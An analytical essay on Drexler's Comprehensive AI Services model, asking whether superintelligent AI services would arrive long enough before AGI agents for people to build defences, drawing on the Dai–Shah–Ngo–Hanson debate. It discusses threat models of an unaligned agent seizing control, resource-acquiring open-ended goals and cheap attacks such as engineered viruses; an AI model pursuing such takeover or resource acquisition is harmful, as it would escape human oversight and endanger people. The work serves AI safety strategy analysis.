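# Will superintelligent AI services arrive well before AGI agents? The timing gap in Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services argument

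## What Drexler's services model says

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of how artificial intelligence could match and then far exceed human ability. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set it out in the technical report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his model, very high ability arrives as a growing collection of AI services, each of which does a bounded job for a client. People might later use those services to help build a single artificial mind with plans of its own. Drexler hopes that by then they will also have used the services to protect themselves.

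How reassuring this is depends on the gap, meaning the time between the arrival of services far better than any human expert and the arrival of the first dangerous agent. People can build a good deal of protection with the services if the gap is ten years, but very little if it is ten days. How useful the model is as a guide to strategy therefore depends on the length of the gap.

Drexler wrote the report as a series of Google Docs, which he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. The institute published them together in January 2019 as forty numbered sections, often only loosely connected. He warns in the preface that his framing of the basic concepts had shifted over those two years and that he had made only a modest effort to make the terms consistent. One month after publication, OpenAI released its first paper on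 GPT-2, an early large language model. The report therefore came just before single models trained on large amounts of text began to do many different jobs. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, though he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services and the technology had developed differently.

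### The picture Drexler was answering

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better successor, which could do the same, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the same Oxford institute as Drexler, explored the dangers in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

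In the scenario Drexler draws from this literature, the whole feedback loop runs inside one system. The system improves itself until it surpasses individual humans and then human civilisation, while acting in the world on its own goals. The people who confront it have only weak AI to help them.

Bostrom listed six abilities that could let an AI system shape the world's future, among them hacking, strategic planning and social manipulation. He called them "superpowers" when an agent has them to a sufficient degree, meaning that its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. At most one agent can therefore have a given superpower at a time. An agent that can break into any computer from 2019 has no hacking superpower in a world where equally able systems have already fixed the computers' security flaws.

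Drexler largely accepts Bostrom's account of a superintelligent agent and agrees that such a system could be catastrophic for humanity, and even threaten its existence. He disputes the assumption that the agent would emerge in a world without other advanced AI.

### A bounded job: the case of translation

LessWrong, an online forum where people debated the report, defines an AI service as a system that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Drexler describes services in nearly the same words and adds that a service has a client, which can be a person or other software.

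Drexler's standard example is machine translation. The task ends when the system has translated the text it was given, but this doesn't limit what knowledge the system can use. To translate chemistry textbooks and novels really well, it needs to know chemistry and a good deal of history and human psychology. Drexler expected strong incentives to supply more and more of this knowledge, a process that had already begun when he wrote. Google had trained its neural translator on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and a later version handled twelve language pairs with a single network. Researchers found that sentences with the same meaning lay close together in that network's internal representations, whatever language they came from. The network had acquired something like a language-independent code for meaning, although all it did was translate.

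The blogger Scott Alexander extended the example in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report. He imagined a future Google Translate that knows hundreds of languages, easily handles multilingual puns and catches subtleties that native speakers miss. It would still be a translation app, with no wish to take over the world or even to get better at translating.

Alexander's translator would be superintelligent-level, or SI-level, meaning far above the best human performance at its task. This term is narrower than "superintelligence", which since Good has usually meant one entity that beats people at everything. A world could have SI-level translation and chip design while its AI systems still gave mediocre strategic advice. Drexler also separates competence from learning. A brilliant engineer who could no longer form new memories would still be brilliant, and each released version of an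 AI system can likewise stay unchanged until its developers replace it with a better one.

Around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked in conversation that a machine with the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. Bostrom generalised the point, arguing that an agent, whatever its final goal, will usually have reason to keep itself in existence, become more intelligent and acquire resources. Drexler replies that this reasoning applies only to goals that reach into the future. A system with a bounded job, such as translating one sentence with a fixed amount of computing, gains nothing from a scheme that would produce results next year, and developers who optimise the system for speed and economy will tend to remove any steps toward one.

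Minsky's chess machine is dangerous because it has no limit on time or resources, even though chess is a very narrow subject. The same program would be a service if it ran for a limited time on a fixed computer. Likewise, a translator can have broad knowledge and still be a service.

That argument concerns what a system has reason to do, given the task its developers optimised it for. The definition alone does not establish whether training reliably produces systems that stay within that task.

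### The AGI agent

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The AGI agent of Drexler's report is a single system in which four traits come together. A real system can have some of them and lack the others, so it helps to keep them apart:

- It is general. One system can perform, or learn to perform, more or less any intellectual task.
- It is autonomous, in that it decides on its own actions in the world and carries them out, with no client who sets each job and takes delivery.
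- It modifies itself. The machinery that develops new abilities sits inside the agent and works on the agent. Ordinary AI development keeps the two apart: engineers pool data from many copies of a product, train a successor centrally, test it and then release it. A self-driving car can benefit in this way from the experience of a whole fleet without ever rewriting its own software.
- Its goals are open-ended. There is no point at which the work is finished and no budget beyond which it must stop. Drexler's example is a system that maximises money.

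A superb translator that draws on half of human knowledge has some of the first trait but none of the other three. A self-driving car has some of the second. Alexander raises a harder case, planning the defence against a nuclear attack. There are few past examples to train on, and a planner would need something like common sense. According to Slate Star Codex, Drexler thinks such work may require new kinds of AI system, with broad models of the world and the ability to learn on the fly, but that the planner could still be a service.

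Drexler does not object to agents. His abstract calls them "a class of service-providing products", and he expects people to want AI systems that plan and act in the world. The self-driving car perceives, plans and acts, but only until the trip ends. So the commercial success of AI agents, in the software industry's current sense of the term, does not by itself refute the model. An agent that repairs a fault in a program within a set budget and then stops is consistent with it. A system with all four traits would be hard to reconcile with the model if it appeared before SI-level services or soon after them.

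Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and he warns that coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. The timing gap may therefore have no clear end. A product could gain autonomy in one version and longer-running goals in the next, and observers could reasonably disagree about which release was the first AGI agent.

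### How a collection of services becomes general

Drexler's model includes a service that makes new services. Without it, a collection of separate tools would not look much like general intelligence, since there would always be some job that none of them could do.

Drexler treats general intelligence as an open-ended ability to acquire new capabilities. A person acquires a capability by learning, which changes the person. In software, acquiring a capability means building a system that has it, and the system that does the building does not have to change. If a collection of services includes some that can build whatever a client asks for, the collection as a whole has this open-ended ability, although no single service does.

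Suppose a client wants something that no existing service provides. One service interprets the request and asks for clarification where it is vague. Others propose designs, and a model trained to predict human approval and disapproval checks the proposals for unwelcome consequences. Other services build and test the new system, then monitor it after release, collect users' feedback and prepare upgrades. Drexler also includes a service that coordinates all the others behind a seamless interface, so a user might well think they were dealing with a single versatile assistant.

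Drexler also pictures services as tiles covering a floor of possible tasks. A task that falls between the tiles drops to a lower layer of broader, slower and more expensive services that make new tiles. The layer below that does AI research in general.

Drexler can therefore say that the "C" in CAIS is "effectively equivalent" to the "G" in AGI. "Comprehensive" and "general" refer to the same range of abilities, and the two models differ in how those abilities fit together.

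Drexler expects AI research to be almost fully automated, because it consists of tasks that services can take over one at a time. Alexander's Slate Star Codex review is misleading on this point. It describes human researchers still applying the services' insights by hand, and calls automating every part of AI research a weird project that would be nobody's first choice. Drexler thinks the feedback from automation could be very fast, and claims only that it requires no self-modifying agent. The services model is therefore not a forecast of slow progress. This matters for the timing gap because, if services improve quickly, the means of building an agent may also arrive quickly.

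Drexler treats the "C" in CAIS as equivalent to the "G" in AGI, and says that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could provide services beyond the scope of CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejected it as infeasible or incoherent. This follows from the definition of "comprehensive", so it doesn't show when the services will arrive. Drexler usually calls them "asymptotically comprehensive", meaning that the collection keeps approaching full coverage, and some tasks reach SI level well before others. The start of the gap is therefore as blurred as its end, and it matters a great deal which services come early, since SI-level translation, for example, would be of little use in building defences.

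The equivalence also means that completed CAIS could end the gap, because a collection of services that can build anything a client asks for can build an AGI agent. Drexler says explicitly that the possible services include building "unaligned" AGI agents, whose goals are not those of the people around them.

### Can, will, and by long enough

Three claims are easy to confuse: that SI-level services can come before AGI agents, that they will, and that the gap will be long enough to matter.

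Drexler's wording shifts between the first two. In the heading of section 32.2, he writes that general SI-level capabilities "can precede AGI agents". In section 29.3 he makes the stronger claim that broad SI-level services "will (or readily could)" precede SI-level agents. In the afterword he calls it a robust conclusion that "we should expect" such services to precede advanced agents, whatever one thinks of the agents' own prospects. These differences matter, even though some of them probably arose because the report began as separate documents.

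The claim that services "can precede" AGI agents is about possibility: SI-level ability doesn't have to come from an AGI agent. Someone who expects a reckless developer to build the agent first could still accept it. "Will precede" is a forecast, which would be false if that developer succeeded. The phrase in section 29.3 covers both, since "readily could" stays true even if people pass up the opportunity. Drexler devotes his fourth section to the point that the model both describes how AI development tends to go and recommends that it go that way. But the recommendation supports the forecast only if people follow it. His later review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, makes the forecast look less secure than it did in 2019. He writes that the world so far seems to be one of AI services, but also that language models suggest general agentic systems "may be more directly accessible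 than previously thought".

Neither claim specifies how long the gap would last. "Can" and "will" would both be right even if SI-level services arrived only a month before an AGI agent. Drexler writes that so many people want to realise the dream of AGI that somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it. His strategy depends on the third claim, because people must design, test and deploy their defences before there is an SI-level agent to oppose them. In Section 32, where he sets out that strategy, he doesn't estimate how long the work would take or how long the gap would last.

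## Why services were expected to come first

Drexler's forecast that services will come first rests on his view that AI systems can take over AI research one job at a time. He builds up the argument in section 1 and sections 10 to 13 of his Future of Humanity Institute report. With its steps put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI can take over human tasks piece by piece.
2. AI research and development (R&D) consists of human tasks, none of which needs an all-round mind.
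3. AI can therefore take over AI research piece by piece, and progress speeds up without any system improving itself.
4. Developers who have the technology to build a self-improving agent could first use it to speed up ordinary AI development.
5. Services grow out of the way people already build AI, while agents need "conceptual breakthroughs".
6. Agents are also more complex, because a single autonomous system has to contain everything that a collection of services can do.

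Conclusion: SI-level services arrive before SI-level agents.

### Automating research without a self-improving system

Drexler's R&D automation argument starts from the hypothesis that AI will let people gradually automate and speed up all human tasks. He reasons that whatever people still do in AI research is a human task, so AI will automate and speed that up too.

The deduction is valid, and it depends mostly on the word "all". Drexler argues that people who already expect very advanced AI can't exempt AI research from that expectation. Someone who thinks machines will never be able to choose a good research problem can reject the hypothesis, but should also doubt that an AGI agent is possible, since it would have to choose research problems too.

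When Drexler wrote, researchers had automated a few narrow parts of AI research. Programs searched for good settings for a training run. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, had discovered new network designs and new methods for adjusting a network during training. In each case, a person first had to define the range of options. Drexler expected this step, and fundamental innovation generally, to depend on human insight "for some time to come". He thought partial automation would still speed up research a good deal, because much of the work is testing and combining ideas.

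None of this requires a system that works on itself. Designing chips, writing benchmarks and inventing training algorithms are different jobs, and a system that does one of them needn't be good at the others. Human researchers have improved AI for decades in the same loosely connected way without modifying their own brains. Drexler has kept to this view. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his more recent writing, includes among its lessons why recursive improvement looks "much more inevitable" than recursive self-improvement.

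How much research speeds up depends on what people still have to do. If services did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the last tenth at their old pace, research would go only ten times faster. Improvements may also become harder to find as the easy ones run out. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research group Forethought concludes from empirical evidence that the feedback from automated research could outweigh these diminishing returns.

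Forethought also describes future systems that might handle AI development from framing a research question to refining the finished AI. Such a system would still be a service if it delivered a new model and stopped. But it would do alone what Drexler divided among many services, and if the model it delivered was its own successor, the process would differ little from self-improvement. The prospect is no longer remote. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) says the leading American laboratories are automating large fractions of their research and engineering.

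However, fast AI research doesn't guarantee SI-level services in every field. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence. If Reed is right, AI systems could do all the work of AI research and still be mediocre at, say, designing defences against a pandemic. The gap would then start some time after AI research is automated, because the people preparing defences need SI-level services in the fields where they have to defend themselves.

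### Ordinary development gets the technology first

In section 11, Drexler considers the scenario he is arguing against, in which a system improves itself until it can take over the world. He points out that even there, the system becomes good at improving AI before it understands the world and plans well enough to seize control. So there is a stage at which developers have a system that is very good at AI development but lacks the other abilities it would need to take over.

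Developers will also have worked with weaker versions of the system and will know how to train and use it. Drexler thinks they would naturally apply it to ordinary development tasks. He writes that packaging it as an opaque, self-improving agent "might or might not be among those tasks". He expects little demand for such an agent because he thinks it would offer no compelling value over services.

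In a LessWrong comment on Drexler's report, Adrià Garriga-Alonso gave a related reason to expect separate abilities to arrive before a system that combines them. A self-improving robot has to control its body and also do AI research. Neither ability depends directly on the other, so researchers will probably demonstrate an advance in one of them on its own before they have a robot that does both.

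These are good reasons to think an agent won't arrive before the abilities it is made of, but they don't establish how long people will have those abilities before somebody combines them into an agent.

### "Not earlier" is weaker than "later"

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI safety, noticed this problem in the LessWrong discussion of Drexler's report. Dai could not see what in the report supported Drexler's period of unopposed preparation. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, whose summary had started the discussion, skimmed the table of contents and suggested half a dozen sections to check. Dai answered that most of them gave reasons to think only that AGI "won't come earlier than CAIS", not that it would come later.

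It helps to write the two claims down. Let S be the date on which SI-level services arrive and A the date of the first SI-level agent. An argument that agents won't come earlier establishes that

A ≥ S,

which is true even if both arrive on the same day. Drexler's strategy needs

A ≥ S + P,

where P is the preparation time, meaning the time people need to design, test and deploy defences that would hold against an SI-level agent. No argument for the first inequality, however strong, can establish the second unless P is zero.

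Drexler's main claims about order compare as follows:

| Claim | What follows about the dates |
|---|---|
| AI can automate AI research task by task (sections 1 and 10) | Services don't have to wait for an agent. Nothing follows about when an agent arrives. |
| Developers could first use agent-building technology for ordinary development (section 11) | Agents need not come earlier. Both may arrive together. |
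| Agents need breakthroughs that services don't (section 12) | Agents come later, by as long as the breakthroughs take. |
| Agents are more complex than services (section 13) | Agents come later, by as long as the extra work takes. |

Only the claims about breakthroughs and complexity imply that AGI agents will arrive later than services. Shah's list also included sections where Drexler argues that strong optimisation keeps a system focused on its task, that complex jobs divide into subtasks, and that specialists have advantages over generalists. If Drexler is right about these three points, services will be very good, but an agent could still arrive at the same time.

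### The missing breakthroughs

Dai's best guess was that Drexler's delay came from two sentences in section 12 of the Future of Humanity Institute report. In one, Drexler writes that people widely regard the AGI model as requiring conceptual breakthroughs. In the other, he lists this requirement as a difference between AGI and CAIS, which doesn't need them. He doesn't identify the breakthroughs or cite anyone for the opinion.

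The second sentence covers the breakthroughs needed both to build an agent and to use it safely. A careful developer would wait for both kinds, but a single person willing to build an unsafe agent could end the gap once the first kind had been made.

Shah tried to identify a specific missing capability. He wrote that all the techniques of the time produced systems that optimise over a limited period, and that it was quite unclear how to use them to build something that pursues goals over the very long term. Dai replied that it was also unclear how to use current techniques for many other things. Comprehensive services would need breakthroughs too, and he asked why the one for pursuing very long-term goals should come last.

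This seems to me the weakest point in Drexler's case for a delay.

Drexler expected fundamental innovations to keep depending on human insight, and in 2019 nobody could build superintelligent services for strategy or scientific research just by extending existing practice. The breakthrough premise therefore produces a gap only if the innovation that agents need comes after the innovations that services need, and Drexler gives no argument for that order.

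Shah shared Drexler's intuition that long-term planning is hard in a more fundamental way, but said he did not really know why. He suggested that the intuition might come from the state of machine learning in 2019, which seemed very good at learning tasks and very bad at explicit reasoning, or from engineers' tendency to build systems from parts they can understand and predict. He agreed with Dai that the point was an important crux, and that the arguments were "not sufficiently strong that everyone should believe Eric's position".

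Another of Drexler's claims makes the delay look even shorter. In section 13, he remarks that if someone assumes an unexplained breakthrough in machine learning to get an AGI agent, he could assume the same breakthrough for services. That is a fair reply to people who think only agents would benefit. But if services become superintelligent because of that breakthrough, they and AGI agents may arrive very close together.

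The other is R&D automation itself, which would also speed up the search for the agent's missing piece. If finding that piece would take human researchers another three years, services that make research ten times faster would cut the time to less than four months.

### The extra complexity of an agent

Drexler's claim about complexity is mainly a reply to people who expect agents early because a self-improving machine sounds simple. In section 13, he argues that this simplicity is an illusion, because such a machine would have to do everything a fully automated AI research organisation does, and treating the organisation as a single machine makes none of that work easier.

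This reply is persuasive, but it shows only that agents are no simpler than services. To predict a delay, Drexler must also claim that fitting all these abilities into one autonomous, self-modifying system takes substantial extra work. He makes that claim in a few sentences and doesn't estimate how much work it would take. Dai asked why integration should add more than negligible complexity. Drexler wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut the argument.

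Shah expected services first for a different reason, and that reason does imply a delay. Systems built from separate, structured parts tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. For any particular task, he expected developers to start with such systems and gradually replace them with integrated ones, trained as a whole, once they had enough computing power, data and model capacity. He pointed to computer vision and language processing, where this had already happened.

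The length of Shah's delay depends on how quickly computing power and data grow, and may differ from task to task. The delay is also only until *integrated* systems arrive, and these need not be AGI agents. For example, a translator trained as a single opaque network is integrated, but its task ends when it finishes the text. Shah treated integration and agency separately, and thought it reasonable to predict that integrated systems would stay specialised for bounded tasks.

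### If one learning algorithm came early

Shah also considered what would happen if researchers discovered a single very powerful learning algorithm, able to learn nearly anything, before services became comprehensive. Building agents would then not require developing comprehensive services first. Shah predicted that somebody would build an AGI agent, because it could bring large economic benefits that services had not already captured. In Drexler's scenario, services capture most of those benefits before an agent becomes possible.

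The exception depends on how developers use the new algorithm, as well as on its discovery. John Maxwell, another participant in the discussion of Drexler's report, argued that generality and goal-directedness are separate properties, so developers could put the algorithm inside each service without making any of them more of an agent. Shah, whose prediction was about what people would do with the algorithm, mostly agreed.

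He didn't think the discovery was especially likely. The services model extends past trends, while the alternatives he considered need something qualitatively new. An early agent would need the algorithm. Emulating human brains would need a complete map of a human brain, and researchers had not turned such a map into results even for the tiny worm *C. elegans*. He therefore thought the services model was more likely than any one alternative, though probably not more likely than all of them combined.

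Drexler considers a similar case in section 30 of the Future of Humanity Institute report. He supposes that general intelligence is an indivisible capacity to learn, and that developers are about to build an untrustworthy system that has it. He proposes that they return to saved earlier versions and rerun the development with variations. Competing systems would try to produce the most compact "learning kernel" that could still learn a wide range of test jobs, such as translation, robot control and theorem proving. A kernel this compact would have no room for knowledge of geography, history or people, so it would lack the knowledge to plan against people. Developers could then use it to build services.

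This lets a careful laboratory that is close to building an agent build services instead. It doesn't restore the forecast that services will come first, because the laboratory has to choose to do this, and any competitor with the same algorithm can still build the agent.

### Ngo's partial agreement

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, discussed the model with Drexler several times and remained sceptical of many of his conclusions. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), he is nevertheless "broadly sympathetic" to the claim that services will be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone develops a single superhuman AGI. By this he means one system that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as any human.

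His reason is that deep learning might keep succeeding at tasks with plenty of training data without learning to reason in general ways. For example, a system trained on court documents could imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases without understanding law as people do. If the same happened across most professions, society could change enormously before AI became dangerous in the way Bostrom describes.

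Unlike Drexler's premise about breakthroughs, this argument explains why there would be a delay. AI would automate data-rich jobs first and develop general reasoning later. Evidence could also count against this argument, which fails if training on large amounts of data produces general reasoning.

But Ngo's interval starts earlier than the gap, because it begins when services can replace people at work, and a service that imitates an ordinary lawyer is far below SI level. Also, if services come early only where training data is plentiful, they'll come late for some of the work Drexler most wants them to do, such as defending the world against a superintelligent agent. Nobody has done that before, so there are no examples of successful defences to learn from.

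Ngo doesn't extend his agreement to the most capable systems. He thinks an agent-like AI with open-ended goals is the most likely candidate for the first strongly superhuman AGI, partly because humans, the only general intelligence so far, are like that. He says the services model may be a good model of the early steps towards AGI, but a worse one of the period that worries him most.

### Many small pieces or a few large ones

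Shah's exception depends on whether one discovery can add a lot of ability at once. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, calls this lumpiness. Bergal (2019), who interviewed him, explains it as how much AI progress is likely to come from a few big improvements rather than a slow and steady trickle of small ones.

Hanson had long argued that one small system is unlikely to suddenly improve itself and take over the world, because innovation is rarely that lumpy. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he observes that Drexler makes a somewhat similar argument about tasks. A task is lumpy if splitting it among several services would be much less efficient than giving the whole task to one.

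The gap depends partly on whether innovation is lumpy. If progress comes in small pieces, different abilities arrive at different times and people can use the early ones, whereas one large advance may make services and agents possible together. Drexler expects small pieces. In section 35, he notes that large successes and failures rarely come before smaller ones; for example, small aircraft crashed before large aircraft did. Developers should therefore meet impressive surprises before enormous ones.

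Lumpy tasks could also make services broader. If one broad system does many jobs more efficiently than a set of specialists, the services will be broad, and developers will have the generality of an AGI agent before they try to build one.

Hanson doubts that tasks are so lumpy, citing evidence from business. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms. Economists have since found that a firm tends to do better making something itself than buying it when the work needs close coordination with the firm's central decisions, or when a useful contract with an outsider is hard to write. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and Hanson says most scholars now don't expect unregulated firms to become huge. He complains that people who write about AI risk too readily treat such patterns in business and software as irrelevant.

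The comparison is useful, but it doesn't clearly favour Drexler. Ngo's main example of a task that resists division is writing his own essay, which required him to keep a changing overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. He couldn't see how to split that between a service that understands ideas and one that writes. By Hanson's own test, work that needs such close coordination should be done together. Ngo adds that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks, so if services do too, unifying them would be efficient. A firm that hires a lawyer and an engineer has to pay for two educations, whereas the developer of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted cheaply to many tasks, pays for most of the education once.

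Hanson replies to this kind of point that even the best machine learning systems have a lot of internal structure, and that systems of much larger scope will need more. Ngo could accept that, since he objects only to the idea that modules people specify and understand will compete with ones a system learns for itself. Both could be right about a product that has a lot of internal structure but that customers buy as one very broad system.

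Such a product could still be a service, but it would remove much of the integration work that Drexler's claim about complexity depends on. Steady, incremental innovation also doesn't guarantee a long gap. It makes the abilities more likely to arrive one after another, but with automated research, a hundred small steps might take a month.

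## What the argument for a defended world needs from the gap

Whether a month would be enough depends on what people have to do in it. Drexler describes this work in section 32 of his 2019 report, arguing that a well-prepared world need not fear a superintelligent agent that doesn't share human values. According to Scott Alexander's summary on Slate Star Codex, Drexler hopes that by the time someone builds such an agent, people will have superintelligent services that can detect it, plan how to stop it and design the necessary weapons.

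### The argument in four steps

1. SI-level services can arrive before AGI agents.
2. People could use these services to strengthen their defences.
3. Unopposed preparation makes very strong defences possible.
4. Strong defences can constrain agents that arrive later, whatever those agents want.

Conclusion: SI-level agents with alien goals need not threaten the stability of the world.

Nearly every step in the argument is only about what can happen, and read that way the argument is hard to fault. Anyone who relies on it as a strategy also has to believe that there will be enough time to carry out the steps.

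Drexler gives little support for that in the third step. The word "unopposed" appears in his summary and in the heading of section 32.4, but the section discusses how many resources a civilisation could mobilise once it had SI-level services. He thinks they could be "literally astronomical", because civilisations, like Bostrom's agents, have reason to pursue whatever helps them survive. This concerns how much people could build, and leaves open how long they could keep building before an agent interfered.

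One large attraction of the plan is that it doesn't require anyone to solve the alignment problem for AGI agents, which is the problem of making them want the right things. Services would design the defences and help run them, and the defences would limit what an agent can physically do.

### What people would have to build

Drexler starts from the defensive services that already keep order, such as police, military intelligence and arms control. He thinks their main strategic problem is that nominally defensive systems can also attack. Nuclear deterrence, for example, relies on offensive weapons. One state's protection therefore alarms its neighbours, who arm themselves, a pattern that scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. Drexler imagines superintelligent-level services providing impartial, genuinely defensive security, and he proposes four measures.

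Drexler begins with a design contest in which a red team of SI-level services would invent attacks and a blue team would invent defences. He suggests running simulations that give the attackers the benefit of the doubt about what kinds of technology work, and give the defenders far larger quantities of everything. If a defence still wins by a wide margin, people can build it and supply those quantities in reality.

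The contest would be a big job. Drexler writes that a thorough search would require a good approximation, at least on paper, to what Bostrom calls "technological completion", roughly the point at which a civilisation has every important capability that technology can provide. The designers would therefore need a fair idea of everything an attacker might ever build.

The second measure is to deploy the winning designs early, with more than adequate equipment and computing power. The third is continuous surveillance of the physical world. Those who run it would need to know only enough to put a reliable upper limit on what an untrusted actor could physically do, not what that actor intends. The fourth is physical security, which means using ample resources to forestall the threats that surveillance reveals. Drexler concedes that crude versions might require strong interventions or tight limits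 on what people may possess, and presumes that well-designed ones could be milder.

Surveillance and physical security would continue indefinitely, but people would have to install the equipment for both before a dangerous agent arrived. The gap therefore has to be long enough for them to design and build that equipment.

Drexler calls all this "only an abstract sketch". He sets aside what people would want and how they would behave, and acknowledges that he has raised more questions than he can explore, including whether powerful actors' interests would align well enough for them to act. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his later synthesis of two years of essays, still relies on rapid, coordinated deployment of defensive systems. He comes closest to saying how long the work would take in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), where he writes that an AI-driven change in military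 posture might take "years rather than decades", and that it might take only months in realistic scenarios.

### How long is long enough

The condition from the previous section, A ≥ S + P, can also take the form

A − S ≥ P.

The left side is the gap and the right side is the preparation time. One reply to Richard Ngo's comments on the model stated this condition explicitly, arguing that "given a sufficiently long delay", people could use services to build global systems that control new AGIs much as governments control most people today.

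An invented example shows how the condition works. Suppose that services take six months to design a defence, and that people then install it at an even pace over 24 months, so that P is 30 months. If the gap is G months, the share they have installed when the agent arrives is

(G − 6) / 24,

or zero if G is below 6, and all of it if G is above 30. Now suppose that better services make both phases five times faster. Design takes 1.2 months, installation takes 4.8, and P falls to six months.

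| | Gap of 3 months | Gap of 12 months | Gap of 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = 30 months | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| P = 6 months | 37.5% | 100% | 100% |

The same three months allow none of the defence to be installed in one case and more than a third of it in the other. The share installed depends on the ratio of the gap to the preparation time, so a forecast of the gap in months is of little use on its own.

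The second row assumes that the gap stays the same while the defenders speed up, but services that speed up defence would probably speed up the building of agents too. If they make both five times faster, a 12-month gap shrinks to 2.4 months, and people still install only 25% of the defence. Faster services improve the result only if they speed up defence more than they speed up the building of agents. There is some reason to expect the opposite, because an agent is mostly software and Drexler's defences include a lot of hardware. If services made design five times faster but installation still took 24 months, people could install 45% of the defence even if the gap stayed at 12 months, compared with 100% if installation were five times faster too.

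The percentages also don't translate directly into safety. Installing secure software in a quarter of the world's power stations makes those stations better protected. A surveillance network that covers a quarter of the world is much less useful, because defenders still can't put an upper limit on what an agent might be building in the other three quarters.

Deciding when the gap starts is also difficult. In a footnote to *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Drexler predicts the order in which advanced AI will provide the abilities that matter for security. He puts provably secure software first, because AI is already improving quickly at coding and proving theorems. Verification systems come next, since they need trustworthy software, followed by a huge expansion of manufacturing. Designing and deploying new systems on a large scale needs that manufacturing capacity.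 The overwhelming deployment of defences comes last, because it depends on everything else. Drexler adds that rapid progress could drastically shorten the timetable without changing the order.

If he is right, preparation can't finish until the last of these abilities arrives. An agent that attacks through computer networks may need only the abilities at the start of the list. Anyone who measures the gap from the first SI-level service will overestimate the time available for the physical part of the defence. The software part can start sooner, and people can copy a secure program much faster than they can build a sensor.

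### Dai's objection

Wei Dai's point that "not earlier" is weaker than "later" grew out of a more direct objection to section 32. He asked why someone wouldn't assemble an AGI agent from existing services, or hire services to design one, as soon as that became possible. If someone did, SI-level agents would arrive at almost the same time as SI-level services, and nobody would have time to prepare unopposed.

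Drexler cannot easily rule out someone using AI services to design an unaligned agent. He grants that the services could include building such agents, so a client with unrestricted access could order one. Whether assembling an agent is technically easy is a separate question.

Dai also considered Drexler's answer that nobody would have a compelling reason to build an agent quickly. He replied that such an agent might let its owner take over the world before the defences were ready, and that many people would find this a compelling reason.

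Dai didn't spell out that this motive is strongest while the defences are unfinished and disappears once they work. A visible programme of preparation therefore gives a would-be conqueror a deadline. Starting the preparation could bring the agent's arrival forward, so the two sides of the inequality may not be independent.

Dai concluded that the argument of section 32 either fails or is only a claim about what is possible, which would make it "strategically irrelevant". That is fair if the gap is close to zero, as he believed, but his objection doesn't show that it is. Someone still has to have access to the right services, want an agent and succeed in building one, and each could take time.

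Rohin Shah suspected Drexler would reply that a hastily built agent couldn't take over the world because it would not be much more capable than the cluster of services around it. People might try to take over using the services alone, and might succeed, but Shah read Drexler as arguing only against accidents with AGI, not against malicious use.

Dai didn't think this could be Drexler's position, because Drexler discusses at length how to defend the world against agents in particular. If an agent were little stronger than the services, Dai argued, Drexler could have just explained how ordinary police and armies would deal with human adversaries who use services, and added that the same methods work against an agent. Dai inferred that Drexler thinks agents call for a special effort, which a delay makes possible.

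Shah answered that Drexler does think agents won't be much more capable than services. But many people, including Shah, had repeatedly told Drexler that systems trained as a whole tend to perform better, so an agent would outperform a collection of services. Shah thought Drexler wrote section 32 in response. Shah had talked to Drexler and read earlier drafts, and he thought the early sections represented Drexler's core model, while the later ones mostly answered particular arguments or drew out particular implications.

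This is a plausible account of why section 32 exists, and it means Dai's inference about Drexler's beliefs may be wrong. But if section 32 is a fallback for the case in which agents turn out to be stronger than services, its argument has to work in that case. The defenders would then need a head start, and Drexler hasn't shown that they would get one.

### Strength in place of time

If Shah's suggested reply were correct, the argument would not need a gap. An agent could arrive on the same day as the services, as long as the services opposing it were strong enough relative to it.

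In section 31, Drexler contrasts Bostrom's superpowers with *supercapabilities*, abilities that are enormous by present standards. He writes that supercapabilities are a robust consequence of superintelligence, while superpowers also require a lopsided situation, which may or may not arise.

A long gap is one way to prevent the lopsided situation, for example by giving people time to secure their computers. Drexler notes that practical operating systems with mathematically proven security already existed in 2019. Having many equally capable systems would be another way, and his argument for this in section 33 doesn't involve a gap between services and agents. He argues that developers can train and run any AI architecture as many times as they like, so a new agent would be one of many systems at its level, and the world's total AI capacity would greatly exceed that of any one system.

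In symbols, let *a* be the strength of the agent, *d* the strength that defenders bring to bear on it, and *k* the number of units of defence that it takes to stop one unit of attack. The defence holds if

d ≥ k × a.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the defenders have 20 times the agent's strength. They can stop an attack that takes ten times as much effort to stop as to launch, but not one that takes fifty times as much. An agent can therefore be far weaker than the services around it and still be dangerous, if it finds an attack that takes little effort to launch and far more to stop. Releasing an engineered virus may be such an attack. So even if an agent is "not much more capable than the services", the defenders aren't guaranteed to win.

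The definition of *d* also matters, because a translation service adds nothing to the defence while it is translating. Somebody has to notice the attack, decide to respond and redirect services that have the right equipment and the authority to act. Services might write a software patch within an hour of the first alarm, but they couldn't build a worldwide sensor network or a stockpile of vaccines that quickly. The requirement about strength therefore includes a smaller requirement about time, because whatever people can't build once the attack has begun must already exist.

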